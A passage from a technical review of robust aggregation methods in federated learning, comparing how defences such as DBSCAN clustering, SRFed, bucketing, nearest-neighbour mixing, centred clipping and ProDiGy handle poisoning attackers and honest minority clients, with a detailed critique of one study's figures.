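Reducing each update to one score avoids estimating millions of covariances, but the method suits minority clients poorly. In the safe rounds, the server always splits the clients into two groups and discards one, even though all of them are assumed to be honest. A minority in the discarded group contributes neither to the model nor to the definition of normal behaviour, so the server is likely to keep rejecting it. Sameera and colleagues describe the discarded clients as outliers and sources of low-quality updates.

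The test federations had 50 clients, half of which took part in each round, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Attackers relabelled one class as another, and the researchers measured the share of the relabelled class that the model still recognised. The table shows the results with five safe rounds and 25% malicious clients. The other methods were Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME.

| Data | GShield | Best of the other four |
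|---|---|---|
| Darknet traffic | 76.8% | 0.2% |
| Network intrusions | 83.7% | 59.9% |
| Pictures of clothing | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 97.9% | 87.3% |

These are large gains against label flipping, particularly on the traffic data. They show that the model could still recognise the attacked class, but not which clients' updates it learned this from. The gains also depend on a period without attackers. An attacker present from the first round could influence what the server learns to treat as normal.

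### Starting from a few known honest clients

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, return to DBSCAN but assume that the server knows at least two honest clients. A round works as follows:

1. The server compresses each update to two numbers, using the two directions in which the updates vary most.
2. It measures the distances between the known honest clients and sets Eps to one of the shorter ones, so that the radius adapts as updates shrink.
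3. It runs DBSCAN and looks for the cluster that contains the known honest clients, or the one nearest to them. From that cluster, it keeps only updates within 3 × Eps of a known honest client, which limits the chains that colluding attackers can build.
4. It discards all other clusters but keeps the noise points for a second look.
5. A small neural network generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest cluster. These can act as bridges to scattered honest updates nearby.
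6. The server runs DBSCAN again with the artificial updates included. It averages the real updates in the honest cluster and discards the rest.

Zhang and colleagues expect honest updates to be scattered and malicious ones to be tightly packed, which almost reverses the logic of Khandpur Singh and colleagues. Their method therefore gives a second chance to isolated updates but not to separate clusters. If the known honest clients in the plane example belonged to the majority and Eps were still 0.5, the server would discard the minority of five in step 4 but keep the lone attacker until step 6. The minority would be protected only if its own members were among the clients whose cluster the server keeps, but then the server would drop the majority.

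On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the method lost little or no accuracy under attack. Its accuracy was 81.6% without an attack and between 80.4% and 81.9% under three kinds of attack, whether 10% or 60% of the clients were malicious. At 60%, the accuracy of plain averaging and six other defences fell to about 20% or less in almost every case. This result is consistent with the rule that no defence can give guarantees against a malicious majority, because the server here has extra information about who is honest.

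Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade this defence, in which malicious updates look normal in the two compressed dimensions but differ in the others. Accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%.

There is much less evidence on inclusion. Zhang and colleagues don't state how much the clients' data differed. The artificial updates are meant to keep scattered honest clients from being excluded, but in a news-recommendation test with 10% malicious clients, removing the artificial updates lowered performance by only about 0.1 points. Either few honest clients needed this protection, or excluding them barely affected the average score.

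### Clustering updates that the server cannot read

The methods above compare individual updates, so they conflict with secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. The sum of 20 updates doesn't show whether they formed one group or three, or whether one of them was malicious. Giving the server each update makes clustering possible, but also lets whoever runs the server try to reconstruct clients' private data.

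Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, uses functional encryption to reduce this conflict. With this technique, the server can calculate one agreed function of an encrypted update without decrypting the update itself. In SRFed, the function is a projection. For each layer of the network, the server learns

⟨client's layer, global layer⟩ / ‖global layer‖,

a single number that measures how far the client's layer extends in the direction of the shared model's layer. A network with five layers therefore yields five numbers per client, however many parameters it has.

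The server divides the clients into clusters using these numbers and calculates how similar the members of each cluster are to its centre. It discards the cluster with the lowest average similarity and decrypts only the average of the remaining models. It also sends the list of accepted clients to everyone in the federation, so if it wrongly rejects a client, all the others can see that the client was rejected.

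Lu tested SRFed with 20 clients, up to 50% of them attackers. In a test on handwritten digits with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2, half of the clients relabelled zeros as fours. SRFed's final model still recognised 70% of the zeros, while the other six methods fell to nearly 0%. SRFed also did better than the others on CIFAR-10 with the same parameter, but its performance got worse as the share of attackers grew.

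Encryption is slow, but the clustering adds little time. A full training run on the digits took 28.7 hours, compared with 36.7 hours for an earlier encrypted system that didn't detect attackers and 67.7 hours for one that did.

The server always discards one cluster, even when every client is honest. It is likely to discard a varied minority, since the members may have little in common. Attackers who all send the same model would have a similarity of 1 within their cluster, so the server would keep them. Lu's tests do not cover this kind of collusion, because the attackers in them either flipped labels or added random noise.

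Projections also hide any change at right angles to the shared model. Suppose a layer of the shared model is (3, 4) and an honest client sends (3.3, 4.4), which has a projection of 5.5. An attacker who sends (−4.7, 10.4) also has a projection of 5.5, so the server cannot tell the two layers apart. Encryption that reveals less about each client also gives the server less information for deciding which clients are honest.

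## What the three grouping methods achieved in tests

Khandpur Singh and colleagues tested their approach on one standard dataset in their 2020 conference paper. Their 2023 article reports tests of all three methods on three datasets. On each dataset, the methods rejected 28% to 45% fewer honest minority updates than the quartile filter did. However, the article doesn't report how often any method caught the attacker, and some of its other figures contradict each other.

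### Datasets, clients and attackers

The researchers turned three public datasets into federations. Every client had 1,500 records, 1,400 for training and 100 for testing.

| | Adult Income | Athletes | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | Whether a male Olympic athlete is at least 175 cm tall | Whether a bank customer will open a term deposit |
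| Majority clients | 30, with records of non-Black people | 60, with athletes from other countries | 30, with customers who are not divorced |
| Minority clients | 19, with records of Black people | 29, with athletes from 19 mostly South and South-East Asian countries | 19, with divorced customers |
| Attacker's records | 55% Black high earners, 45% Black low earners relabelled as high earners | 25% tall athletes from the minority countries, 75% short ones relabelled as tall | Include 622 divorced customers who opened no deposit, 90% of them relabelled as having opened one |

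All clients trained a small neural network with two hidden layers for 100 rounds, taking one, two or five local training steps before sending an update. The single attacker had a weight of 2% on the Adult and Bank data and 1.1% on the Athletes data.

Khandpur Singh and colleagues measured fairness by the server's decisions about clients. Equal opportunity is their name for acceptance fairness, which requires equal false-alarm rates for minority and majority clients. Predictive equality requires equal rates of missed attacks:

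P(accepted | malicious, minority) = P(accepted | malicious, majority).

For both conditions they report a number that is 0 when the two sides are equal, presumably the difference between them.

### How often the server rejected honest minority clients

The next table shows how many honest minority updates each method rejected over the 100 rounds. The percentages are out of all the updates the minority clients sent, which was 1,900 on the Adult and Bank data and 2,900 on the Athletes data.

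| Data | Quartile filter | Microaggregation | Gaussian mixture | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 183 (9.6%) | 102 (5.4%) | 131 (6.9%) | 126 (6.6%) |
| Athletes | 385 (13.3%) | 213 (7.3%) | 227 (7.8%) | 234 (8.1%) |
| Bank | 271 (14.3%) | 158 (8.3%) | 172 (9.1%) | 164 (8.6%) |

Microaggregation, which clusters clients by their declared attributes, had the fewest false alarms on all three datasets. The other two methods, which group clients' updates, had only slightly more on the Athletes and Bank data.

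The totals don't show how the rejections were distributed among clients. On the Adult data, the quartile filter's 183 rejections could mean that the server excluded the same two clients in nearly every round, so that the model learned almost nothing from them, or that it rejected each of the 19 clients about once in ten rounds, which would have little effect on any of them.

Khandpur Singh and colleagues also don't say which settings produced these counts. They recommend k = 3 for microaggregation, but the count of 213 on the Athletes data is too high for that setting. If the 29 honest minority clients declare their attributes, the published algorithm puts them into eight clusters of three and one of five. The filter cannot reject anyone in a cluster of three. In the cluster of five, it can reject at most two clients per round, the closest to the average and the farthest from it, or 200 in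 100 rounds. If the attacker declares the same attributes, there are ten clusters of three and the filter rejects nobody. The count must therefore come from a different k or from code that departed from the published protocol.

### Accuracy for the minority, the majority and the attacker

The table below gives the model's accuracy in percent on the test records of minority clients, majority clients and the attacker, in that order. "Best" and "worst" are the settings with the highest and lowest accuracy for minority clients.

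| Method | Adult | Athletes | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile filter, best | 91.3 / 93.6 / 83.0 | 94.0 / 95.9 / 80.2 | 92.0 / 93.0 / 76.6 |
| Quartile filter, worst | 90.0 / 93.1 / 77.1 | 92.3 / 95.5 / 81.2 | 91.1 / 92.1 / 75.7 |
| Microaggregation, best | 97.8 / 98.5 / 74.2 | 96.9 / 99.8 / 80.5 | 97.4 / 98.9 / 78.1 |
| Microaggregation, worst | 91.2 / 93.9 / 80.3 | 92.6 / 94.7 / 81.5 | 92.7 / 94.4 / 76.4 |
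| Gaussian mixture, best | 95.8 / 97.6 / 75.3 | 95.9 / 97.7 / 82.8 | 95.5 / 96.7 / 81.8 |
| Gaussian mixture, worst | 91.2 / 94.0 / 72.5 | 91.1 / 94.2 / 77.6 | 89.1 / 92.7 / 80.6 |
| DBSCAN, best | 97.8 / 96.4 / 78.9 | 96.0 / 96.9 / 79.4 | 96.4 / 97.6 / 82.0 |
| DBSCAN, worst | 91.9 / 93.1 / 78.1 | 89.5 / 90.1 / 82.9 | 90.2 / 91.4 / 78.1 |

With their best settings, all three methods beat the quartile filter for both groups of honest clients. With their worst settings, the mixture model and DBSCAN gave minority clients lower accuracy than the filter did on the Athletes and Bank data.

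Microaggregation worked best with k = 3. Averaged over the three settings for the number of local steps, minority accuracy on the Adult data was 90.7% with the plain quartile filter, 95.9% with k = 3 and 91.9% with k = 5. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets. This may be because k = 3 almost switches the filter off for minority clients, while k = 5 switches it back on. That seems likelier than Khandpur Singh and colleagues' suggestion that larger clusters lose information. They would if the server replaced each update with its cluster's average, but in the published protocol it uses the clusters only to decide which updates to reject.

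For DBSCAN, the researchers recommend a low MinPts, the number of updates needed to form a dense region. On the Adult data, average minority accuracy fell from 96.7% to 94.6% and then 92.5% as MinPts rose from 5 to 15 and 28. But they also raised the radius Eps each time, from 0.5 to 3 and 5, so the tests don't separate the effects of the two settings. Poor settings also made acceptance less equal. With the highest values on the Bank data, the equal-opportunity gap was 2.9 to 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 2.6 under the quartile filter.

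The number of local steps made less difference. Two steps usually gave the highest minority accuracy at each method's best setting, but mostly by less than two points. The article gives no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Adding shared data

Federated averaging loses accuracy when clients hold different mixes of classes, even if there are no attacks and the server accepts every client. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) measured this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*. Accuracy was 81% when every client had the same mix of the ten classes and 44% when each client had only one class.

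They described how unusual client u's mix is by its earth mover's distance from the overall mix:

EMD = Σᵢ |pᵤ(i) − p(i)|,

where pᵤ(i) is the share of class i in the client's records and p(i) is its share in all records. A client with only one of ten equally common classes has an EMD of 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. Zhao and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far federated training can drift from training on pooled data, and the bound grows with this distance. In their tests, accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply. It was 80.9% at an EMD of 0.36, 73.8% at 1.44 and 54.4% at 1.764.

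Because the curve is so steep at the far end, making extreme clients slightly less extreme can help a lot. Their remedy works as follows:

1. The server assembles a dataset with equal numbers of every class, separate from the clients' private data.
2. It trains a starting model on this dataset.
3. It sends every client the starting model and a random part of the shared data.
4. Each client trains on the shared records together with its own, and the server averages the results as usual.

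In the CIFAR-10 test, each client had 4,000 images of one class. Giving every client the same balanced set of 4,000 images halved the EMD to 0.9 and raised accuracy to 74% without a pre-trained starting model. With a pre-trained model, 2,000 shared images gave almost the same result. Zhao and colleagues describe this as sharing only 5% of the data, because 2,000 images are 5% of all the clients' data combined, though they are also half as many as each client already had.

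Shared data could also reduce false alarms, since clients that train partly on the same records should send more similar updates. But the EMD compares only class proportions, so two hospitals with the same proportion of sick patients have an EMD of zero even if one treats children and the other adults. Shared data would help the children's hospital only if it included children's records.

Khandpur Singh and colleagues combined this remedy with their own methods on the Adult data, using one local step. The second row of the table comes from their earlier tests at the same settings.

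| Minority accuracy | Quartile filter | Microaggregation | Gaussian mixture | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With shared data | 81.1% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 86.4% |
| Without shared data | 90.0% | 94.0% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

With shared data, the grouping methods gave minority clients between 5 and 10 points more accuracy than the comparison method. The equal-opportunity gap also narrowed, from 3.5 points to between 1.9 and 2.7. But accuracy was lower with shared data than without it in all four columns, even though sharing data is meant to raise accuracy. The researchers do not comment on this or say how much data they shared.

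The lack of benefit may be partly because there was little imbalance to correct. About 13% of Black people in the Adult data are high earners, compared with 25% of everyone. If each minority client had that mix, its EMD from the whole dataset was only about 0.24, and Zhao and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy at that level on CIFAR-10. A small imbalance doesn't explain why accuracy fell, however.

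The meaning of the first column in the top row is also unclear. The article describes it as the plain method of Zhao and colleagues, while Khandpur Singh writes in the doctoral thesis that it includes the quartile filter. The thesis is more likely to be right, because a server without a filter would accept every client, making the equal-opportunity gap zero.

### Did any method catch the attacker?

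A server that accepted every update would have no false alarms and a perfect equal-opportunity score. False-alarm rates therefore mean little without the rate of missed attacks, which the article does not give.

Khandpur Singh and colleagues instead point out that the model was always less accurate on the attacker's records than on those of honest clients. They treat this as a sign of success, but it may be a sign of failure. They also report a ROC AUC for the attacker, which is the probability that the model scores a random member of one class higher than a random member of the other. Calculating it requires records with two different labels, but on the Adult and Athletes data, all of the attacker's records have the same label after the flipping. They therefore probably scored the attacker's records against the true labels.

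In that case, low accuracy means the model often misclassifies the people the attacker targeted. If the server had kept the attacker out, the model should have been about as accurate for these people as for similar people at honest clients. The published error rates for a model trained without an attacker imply an accuracy of about 90% on the attacker's Adult records and 94% on its Athletes records. The reported accuracies are 73% to 84% on Adult and 77% to 83% on Athletes.

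If accuracy was scored against the flipped labels, the reported figures would not fit a successful defence either. A model that classified everyone correctly would score 55% on the attacker's Adult records and 25% on its Athletes records, well below the reported figures. On the Bank data, accuracy on the attacker's records was higher under the mixture model and DBSCAN than under the quartile filter at all 18 settings. Whether that is good or bad depends on which labels the researchers used.

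The protocol is another reason to doubt that microaggregation with k = 3 caught the attacker. If the attacker declared minority attributes on the Athletes data, it was in a cluster of three and the server could never reject it. On the Adult and Bank data, 15 of the 20 clients declaring minority attributes would be in clusters of three. If the attacker declared nothing, the server would have compared it with the majority and could have rejected it much more easily. The article does not say whether the attacker declared minority attributes or nothing.

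The predictive-equality figures cannot settle the question. The only malicious client has minority data, so the missed-attack rate for majority clients is undefined. Yet the article reports values between 0.002 and 0.042. If the researchers set the undefined rate to zero, these values would be the missed-attack rates for the minority client, and the methods would have caught the attacker at least 95% of the time. But in a single run of 100 rounds, each rate would have to be a whole-number percentage, and most of the reported values are not. They could still be averages over several runs.

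A missed attack may not have mattered much. One client with flipped labels and a weight of 2% has little influence on an average, and the researchers ran no test with the attacker present and the filter off, which would have shown how much damage it could do. The tests also had only one attacker, so they do not cover the kinds of collusion that can defeat microaggregation and DBSCAN.

### Too many minority clients for the data

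The federations needed far more minority records than the datasets contain. The next table compares the two, using the record counts in the article.

| | Adult | Athletes | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records needed for the minority clients | 28,500 | 43,500 | 28,500 |
| Minority records in the dataset | 4,228 | 7,851 | 5,207 |
| Average uses of each record | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Minority clients that could be filled without repeats | 2 | 5 | 3 |
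| Minority share of clients | 38% | 32% | 38% |
| Minority share of the dataset | 9% | 6% | 12% |

The researchers must have used repeated or artificial records, though the article mentions neither. The Adult attacker has the same problem. According to Khandpur Singh, 3,694 of the 4,228 Black people in the data are low earners. That leaves 534 high earners, but a shard of 1,500 records with 55% high earners needs 825.

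If the researchers reused records across minority clients, those clients would have been artificially alike. For example, if each of the 19 Adult clients drew 1,500 different records at random from the 4,228, any two would share about 530, more than a third of their data. Real phones or hospitals rarely share any records. All three methods depend on minority clients sending similar updates, so the tests may have been much easier for the methods than real use would be.

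Copying records may also have leaked test data into training. If the researchers set aside each client's 100 test records after copying, nearly every minority test record would also have been in some client's training data. The model could then score well by memorising. The majority clients on the Adult and Bank data were also short of records, but only by about a tenth.

The reported accuracy on the Adult data is consistent with a leak. *SuperTML* (2019) reported 87.3% for a carefully tuned XGBoost model, a standard method for tabular data. *A Statistical Approach to Adult Census Income Level Prediction* (2018) reported 88.2% and called it the highest accuracy to date. Khandpur Singh and colleagues report between 92.5% and 98.7% for majority clients in a small federated network with an attacker. Their own model, trained on pooled data without an attacker, reached 90.2% for the same group.

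A leak caused by the shortage of records cannot explain all the high accuracy figures. The Athletes dataset had enough majority records, yet accuracy for majority clients still reached 99.8%, compared with 92.8% for the model trained on pooled data.

### Figures that do not fit together

The gains in accuracy are also larger than expected from the change in false alarms. On the Adult data, the server accepted an average of 17.2 of the 19 minority updates per round with the quartile filter and 18.0 with microaggregation. Less than one extra update per round seems unlikely to raise minority accuracy by several points, let alone majority accuracy, particularly if the clients' records overlapped. Something else probably differed between the runs. For example, the researchers may have trained a separate model for each cluster, as their introduction describes.

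The AUCs, by contrast, are puzzlingly low. Khandpur Singh and colleagues report only 0.81 to 0.91 for honest clients on the Adult and Bank data, despite very high accuracy. *Tabular Data* (2024) lists AUCs between 0.91 and 0.93 for seven methods on the Adult data and between 0.93 and 0.94 on the Bank data.

In one case the two measures contradict each other. With k = 3 and two local steps, majority accuracy on the Adult data was 98.7% and the AUC was 0.87. About 26% of non-Black people in the dataset are high earners. If the test records had a similar share, the AUC should have been at least 0.95, because even if every error was on a high earner, the model would have classified 95% of high earners and all low earners correctly.

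The results for the models trained without an attacker have a similar problem. A model's overall accuracy is an average of its accuracies on the two classes, so it must lie between them. For Black people in the Adult data, the published error rates of 12.0% and 8.0% put overall accuracy between 88.0% and 92.0%, but the article gives 87.3%. The published accuracy is below the possible range for all six groups in the three datasets. Khandpur Singh explains in the thesis that these figures are averages over several training runs, but that would not normally take them outside the range.

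This makes the accuracy figures poor evidence that the grouping methods work, but it does not prove that they fail. The false-alarm counts don't depend on the test records, so a leak would not affect them directly, but they do depend on how similar the minority clients were.

### A weak comparison with the quartile filter

Minorities made up about a third of the clients, and a quartile filter can accept a group of that size. If 30 majority clients all send 0 and 19 minority clients all send 1, the average is 0.39, the quartiles of the distances from it are 0.39 and 0.61, and the cut-off is 0.95, so the server accepts everyone. With 45 majority clients and five minority clients, which is close to the real share of Black people in the Adult data, the average is 0.1. Both quartiles and the cut-off are also 0.1, so the server rejects all five minority clients.

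The figures suggest that, in these tests, the quartile filter did not reject honest minority updates much more often than honest majority ones. The article doesn't report the false-alarm rate for majority clients, but it can be estimated from the equal-opportunity gaps. On the Adult data, the gap was 2.1 points with two local steps and 2.5 with five. (The value for one step, 0.238, is about ten times as large and is probably a misprint for 0.0238.) If the minority had the higher rate, the filter rejected about 7% to 8% of honest majority updates, compared with 9.6% of minority ones. The same calculation gives 10% to 11% against 13.3% on the Athletes data, and 12% to 13% against 14.3% on the Bank data. These estimates are rough because the counts and the gaps may come from different settings.

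Most of the false alarms therefore probably came from individual clients in both groups straying from the average. The tests hardly include the situation the methods were designed for, in which a small minority is the only unusual group and the filter removes all of it.

### What a sounder test would need

A repeat of the experiment should set aside the test records first and then use each remaining record only once. Reserving a fifth of the Adult data for testing would leave enough for five minority clients and 45 majority clients with about 670 training records each. The researchers could then vary the minority's share to find out how small a group each method can protect.

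Both groups should contain malicious clients, so that predictive equality is defined, and in some runs these clients should collude or declare false attributes. For every setting, the results should include counts of missed attacks and false alarms for each group and each client. Runs without an attacker and runs without a filter would show how much harm the attack and the defence each do. A filter that rejects the same number of updates at random would show whether a method's choice of which updates to reject helps. Settings such as k, Eps and MinPts should be chosen on separate runs, because an operator can't know in advance which values will give the best test result.

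The quartile filter would probably do much worse in such a test, leaving the grouping methods more room to improve on it. But grouping would also be harder, because five minority clients with no records in common would send less similar updates than the 19 overlapping clients did.

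## Limiting each client's influence instead of excluding clients

A server can accept every update and limit how far any one of them moves the model, instead of using grouping methods to choose more accurately which updates to reject. An honest client with unusual data then loses only part of its influence, but an attacker also keeps some.

### Averaging random groups first

Bucketing comes from the same paper as the mimic attack, in which Karimireddy and colleagues add a step before a robust rule such as the median:

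1. The server shuffles the updates and divides them into buckets of s updates each.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies the robust rule to these averages.

In the example of ten hospitals, the three that treat children send 1 for the parameter that matters only for children. The other seven send 0, so the median is 0 in every round. If the hospitals are instead randomly grouped into buckets of two each round, the median is taken over five bucket averages. In two thirds of rounds, the three children's hospitals land in different buckets, so three of the averages are 0.5 and the median is 0.5. In the other rounds, two of them share a bucket and the median is 0. Over many rounds the median averages 0.33, close to the average of all ten values, 0.3, so the model can learn the parameter.

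Bucketing works because averages vary less than single updates. Here the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.09. In general, the expected squared distance between two honest inputs shrinks by a factor of s, the number of updates averaged in each bucket.

Bucketing can also help attackers. Suppose that none of the ten hospitals treats children, and that three of them are attackers who send 1,000. The ordinary median is still 0. With buckets of two, the attackers land in three different buckets in two thirds of rounds, and the median is then 500. One attacker contaminates its whole bucket, so the share of contaminated inputs can grow by a factor equal to the bucket size, here from 30% to 60%. For a guarantee that holds in every round, *Fixing by Mixing* limits the bucket size to the number of clients divided by twice the number of attackers. With ten clients and three attackers, the limit is 1.67,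 which rules out bucketing because a bucket needs at least two clients.

The original experiments used buckets of two. The data were handwritten digits, sorted so that each client held only some of the digits. In one test, no client attacked, but each digit was about half as common as the one before. In the other, the digits were equally common and five of the 25 clients carried out the mimic attack. The table gives accuracy in percent.

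| Rule | Unequal digits, no attack | With buckets | Mimic attack | With buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing improved the first three robust rules considerably, although none of them outperformed plain averaging. The gains in the first test are weak evidence about the rarest digits, because the test set was as imbalanced as the training set. The five rarest digits together made up only about 3% of the test images, so a model that misclassified all of those images could still score about 97%.

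### Blending each update with its neighbours

Random shuffling reduces variation only on average, and an unlucky shuffle may not reduce it at all. *Fixing by Mixing* replaces it with nearest-neighbour mixing, which involves no chance. The server replaces each client's update with

yᵤ = (1/(n − f)) · Σ Δᵥ,

where the sum covers the n − f updates closest to client u's, including its own. It then applies a robust rule to these blends.

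In the earlier ten-client example, eight majority clients send updates between 0.8 and 1.2, a minority client sends 3.0 and an attacker sends 3.2. With f = 1, each client's blend leaves out the one update farthest from its own. Every majority client leaves out the attacker's update, so its blend is 1.22, the average of the nine honest updates. The minority client and the attacker both leave out the update at 0.8 and get 1.49. Mixing reduces the variance of the honest inputs from 0.41 to 0.007 and raises the median of all ten inputs from 1.05 to 1.22.

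The minority client does much worse if the attacker leaves. Every majority client then excludes the minority client from its blend, so the majority's blends are all 1.00. The minority client's own blend is 1.28, but only an eighth of it comes from its own update, and it does not affect the median. A client with few neighbours therefore formally remains in the federation but has no effect on the model. If there were two minority clients, at 2.9 and 3.0, the majority's blends would include the one at 2.9.

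The children's hospitals face the same problem if that parameter is the only difference between the ten hospitals. With f = 3, the seven other hospitals blend only with one another, and the median is 0 in every round. With f = 2, each of the seven has to include one children's hospital in its blend, and the median is 0.125. Bucketing preserved more of the children's hospitals' influence but gave less protection against attackers.

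The mathematical guarantee improves most when attackers are rare. If a rule has robustness factor κ, mixing first gives it a factor of at most

κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

For the slightly modified Krum with one attacker among 100 clients, the guaranteed factor falls from 6.06 to 0.57. With one attacker among ten, it rises from 6.75 to 6.89, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement.

Mixing helped in tests even when attackers were common. *Fixing by Mixing* divided the handwritten digits very unevenly among the honest clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, and made four of 17 clients malicious. The next table gives each method's accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

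| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

The median and the trimmed mean score the same with bucketing because 17 clients make nine buckets, and a trimmed mean that guards against four attackers keeps only the middle value. All the figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. This overstates how well every method would do in practice, because a server without test data wouldn't know when to stop. The figures also don't show which honest clients contributed to the result.

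### Shortening long updates

Centred clipping limits each update's distance from a reference point. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, use the previous round's combined update v as the reference and calculate

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σᵤ (Δᵤ − v) · min(1, R/‖Δᵤ − v‖).

The server leaves an update unchanged if it is within the clipping radius R of v. It moves any other update straight towards v until it is exactly R away.

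Suppose v is 1.0 and R is 0.5 in the ten-client example. The majority's updates are at most 0.2 from v, so they count in full, and their differences from v cancel out. The minority client's update is 2.0 away. The server shortens this difference to 0.5, so the client's update counts as 1.5 instead of 3.0. It does the same to the attacker, and the result is

1.0 + (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/10 = 1.10.

The minority client keeps a quarter of its influence. If the attacker sent 3,200, the result would still be 1.10, whereas plain averaging would give 321. With R = 2, the minority client would count in full, but so would most of the attacker's update, and the result would be 1.40, above the honest clients' average of 1.22.

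Clipping shortens a whole update without changing its direction from v, so it doesn't erase parameters that only a minority of clients can teach. If v starts at 0 and R is 0.5, the three children's hospitals move their parameter to 0.15 in one round. If all ten hospitals kept sending the same updates, the parameter would settle at 0.21, below the honest average of 0.3. The median would leave it at 0.

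Karimireddy and colleagues showed a similar effect with 16 clients, none of them malicious. They shuffled the digits among the clients but made each digit half as common as the one before, and every client calculated its gradient from a single image. The median, the geometric median and Krum reached no more than about 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit. In Malkani's federations of real hospitals, clipping also barely reduced performance on average when nobody attacked.

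The proven guarantee covers at most 10% malicious clients. It is also very loose, since it allows a squared error of up to 4,000 times the product of the share of attackers and the typical squared distance between honest updates. The researchers did not try to lower that constant.

Even if each client's influence is limited in every round, it can still add up over many rounds. Attackers can hide small changes in the random noise of honest gradients and push in the same direction every time. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this leaves a lasting error, even with i.i.d. data, under any method that does not track which client sent what in earlier rounds, including centred clipping by itself. Having clients send momentum instead of single gradients removes much of the honest noise and makes the steady push easier to detect, but it doesn't make a minority client's updates look more typical.

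The radius is hard to choose because the right value depends on how much honest clients differ, and updates usually shrink as training proceeds. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) sets the limit from the updates. The server shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next longest, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f) rounded down, and then applies a robust rule. In tests on digits, this helped most when clients' data differed strongly or there were many attackers.

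With one attacker among ten clients, k is 1, so the server would shorten the attacker's update from 3.2 to 3.0 and leave the minority client's alone. If the attacker left and the server still guarded against one, it would shorten the minority client's update from 3.0 to 1.2. An automatic limit saves the operator from guessing a radius, but it can still shorten a lone unusual client's update when there is no attacker.

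### Scoring closeness and excessive similarity

Attackers who collude often send almost identical updates, so a rule based on closeness favours them. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) therefore gives each client two scores and multiplies them. A client gets a high combined score only if its update is reasonably close to the others and its nearest neighbours are not too alike.

The closeness score is

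1 / Σᵢ dᵤᵢ², for i from f to n − f − 1,

where dᵤᵢ is the distance from client u's update to its i-th nearest neighbour. The sum skips the f − 1 nearest neighbours, which could be accomplices, and the f farthest, which could be attackers. The dissimilarity score is

σ/‖μ‖,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a small group made up of the client's update and its f − 1 nearest neighbours. If f attackers send the same update, σ is 0 and so is their total score. The server gives no weight to the f clients with the lowest scores and averages the others in proportion to their scores. ProDiGy therefore combines graded influence with exclusion.

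Suppose six majority clients send 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, two minority clients send 3.0 and 3.1, and two attackers both send −1. With f = 2, the attackers score 0. The minority clients are not excluded, but they are far from most clients and very similar to each other, so both scores reduce their weight. Together they receive less than 2% of the total weight, although they are a quarter of the honest clients. If the attackers leave and f stays at 2, the minority clients have the two lowest scores and receive no weight.

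The formula also fails if f is 1, because the small group then contains only the client itself, so σ is 0 for everyone and no client receives any weight. Attackers can also exploit the division by ‖μ‖. If two attackers send tiny, opposite updates, their mean is zero and their scores become enormous. They would then dominate the average and nearly halt training. Ergisi and colleagues leave the search for the best attack on their method, and any proof of its robustness, to future work.

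The method did well against standard attacks. The next table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, with three attackers among ten clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and ten local training steps per round. Random guessing would score 10%. The two middle columns show results for nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the named rule.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Mixing + trimmed mean | Mixing + clipping | ProDiGy |
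|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 77.0 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| Updates hidden within the honest spread | 14.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 | 66.1 |
| Honest average reversed, small | 68.2 | 53.5 | 59.9 | 68.3 |
| Honest average reversed, very large | 10.0 | 69.4 | 47.9 | 68.1 |
| Flipped labels | 58.8 | 58.0 | 61.8 | 62.7 |
| Attacker's own update reversed | 10.0 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 61.5 |

ProDiGy was the only method whose performance never dropped far, though it was not the best in every row. Clipping did badly against very large updates, probably because its fixed radius of 10 still let the attackers outweigh the honest clients.

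The main weakness was the attack in the last row. Honest clients' updates differed so much that an honest update was sometimes closer to a reversed one than to another honest one. When clients also used momentum, Ergisi and colleagues measured 46.7% for ProDiGy under this attack and 64.0% for plain averaging. In the same setting without an attack, ProDiGy reached 66.2% and mixing with the trimmed mean reached 77.0%.

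The ProDiGy experiments also used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer, so the differences between clients were real. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, ProDiGy's accuracy was at least 79% under all five attacks, while every other method's accuracy fell below 6% under at least one. However, the server knew the number of attackers in advance, and the results don't include the weight each honest client received.

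### A personal model for each client

The methods so far all produce one model, so the fourth hospital in the blood-pressure example still has to share an estimate with hospitals whose patients are different. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, have each client train a second model for its own use. If w* is the shared model and Fᵤ is the loss on client u's data, the client chooses the personal model v that minimises

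Fᵤ(v) + (λ/2) · ‖v − w*‖².

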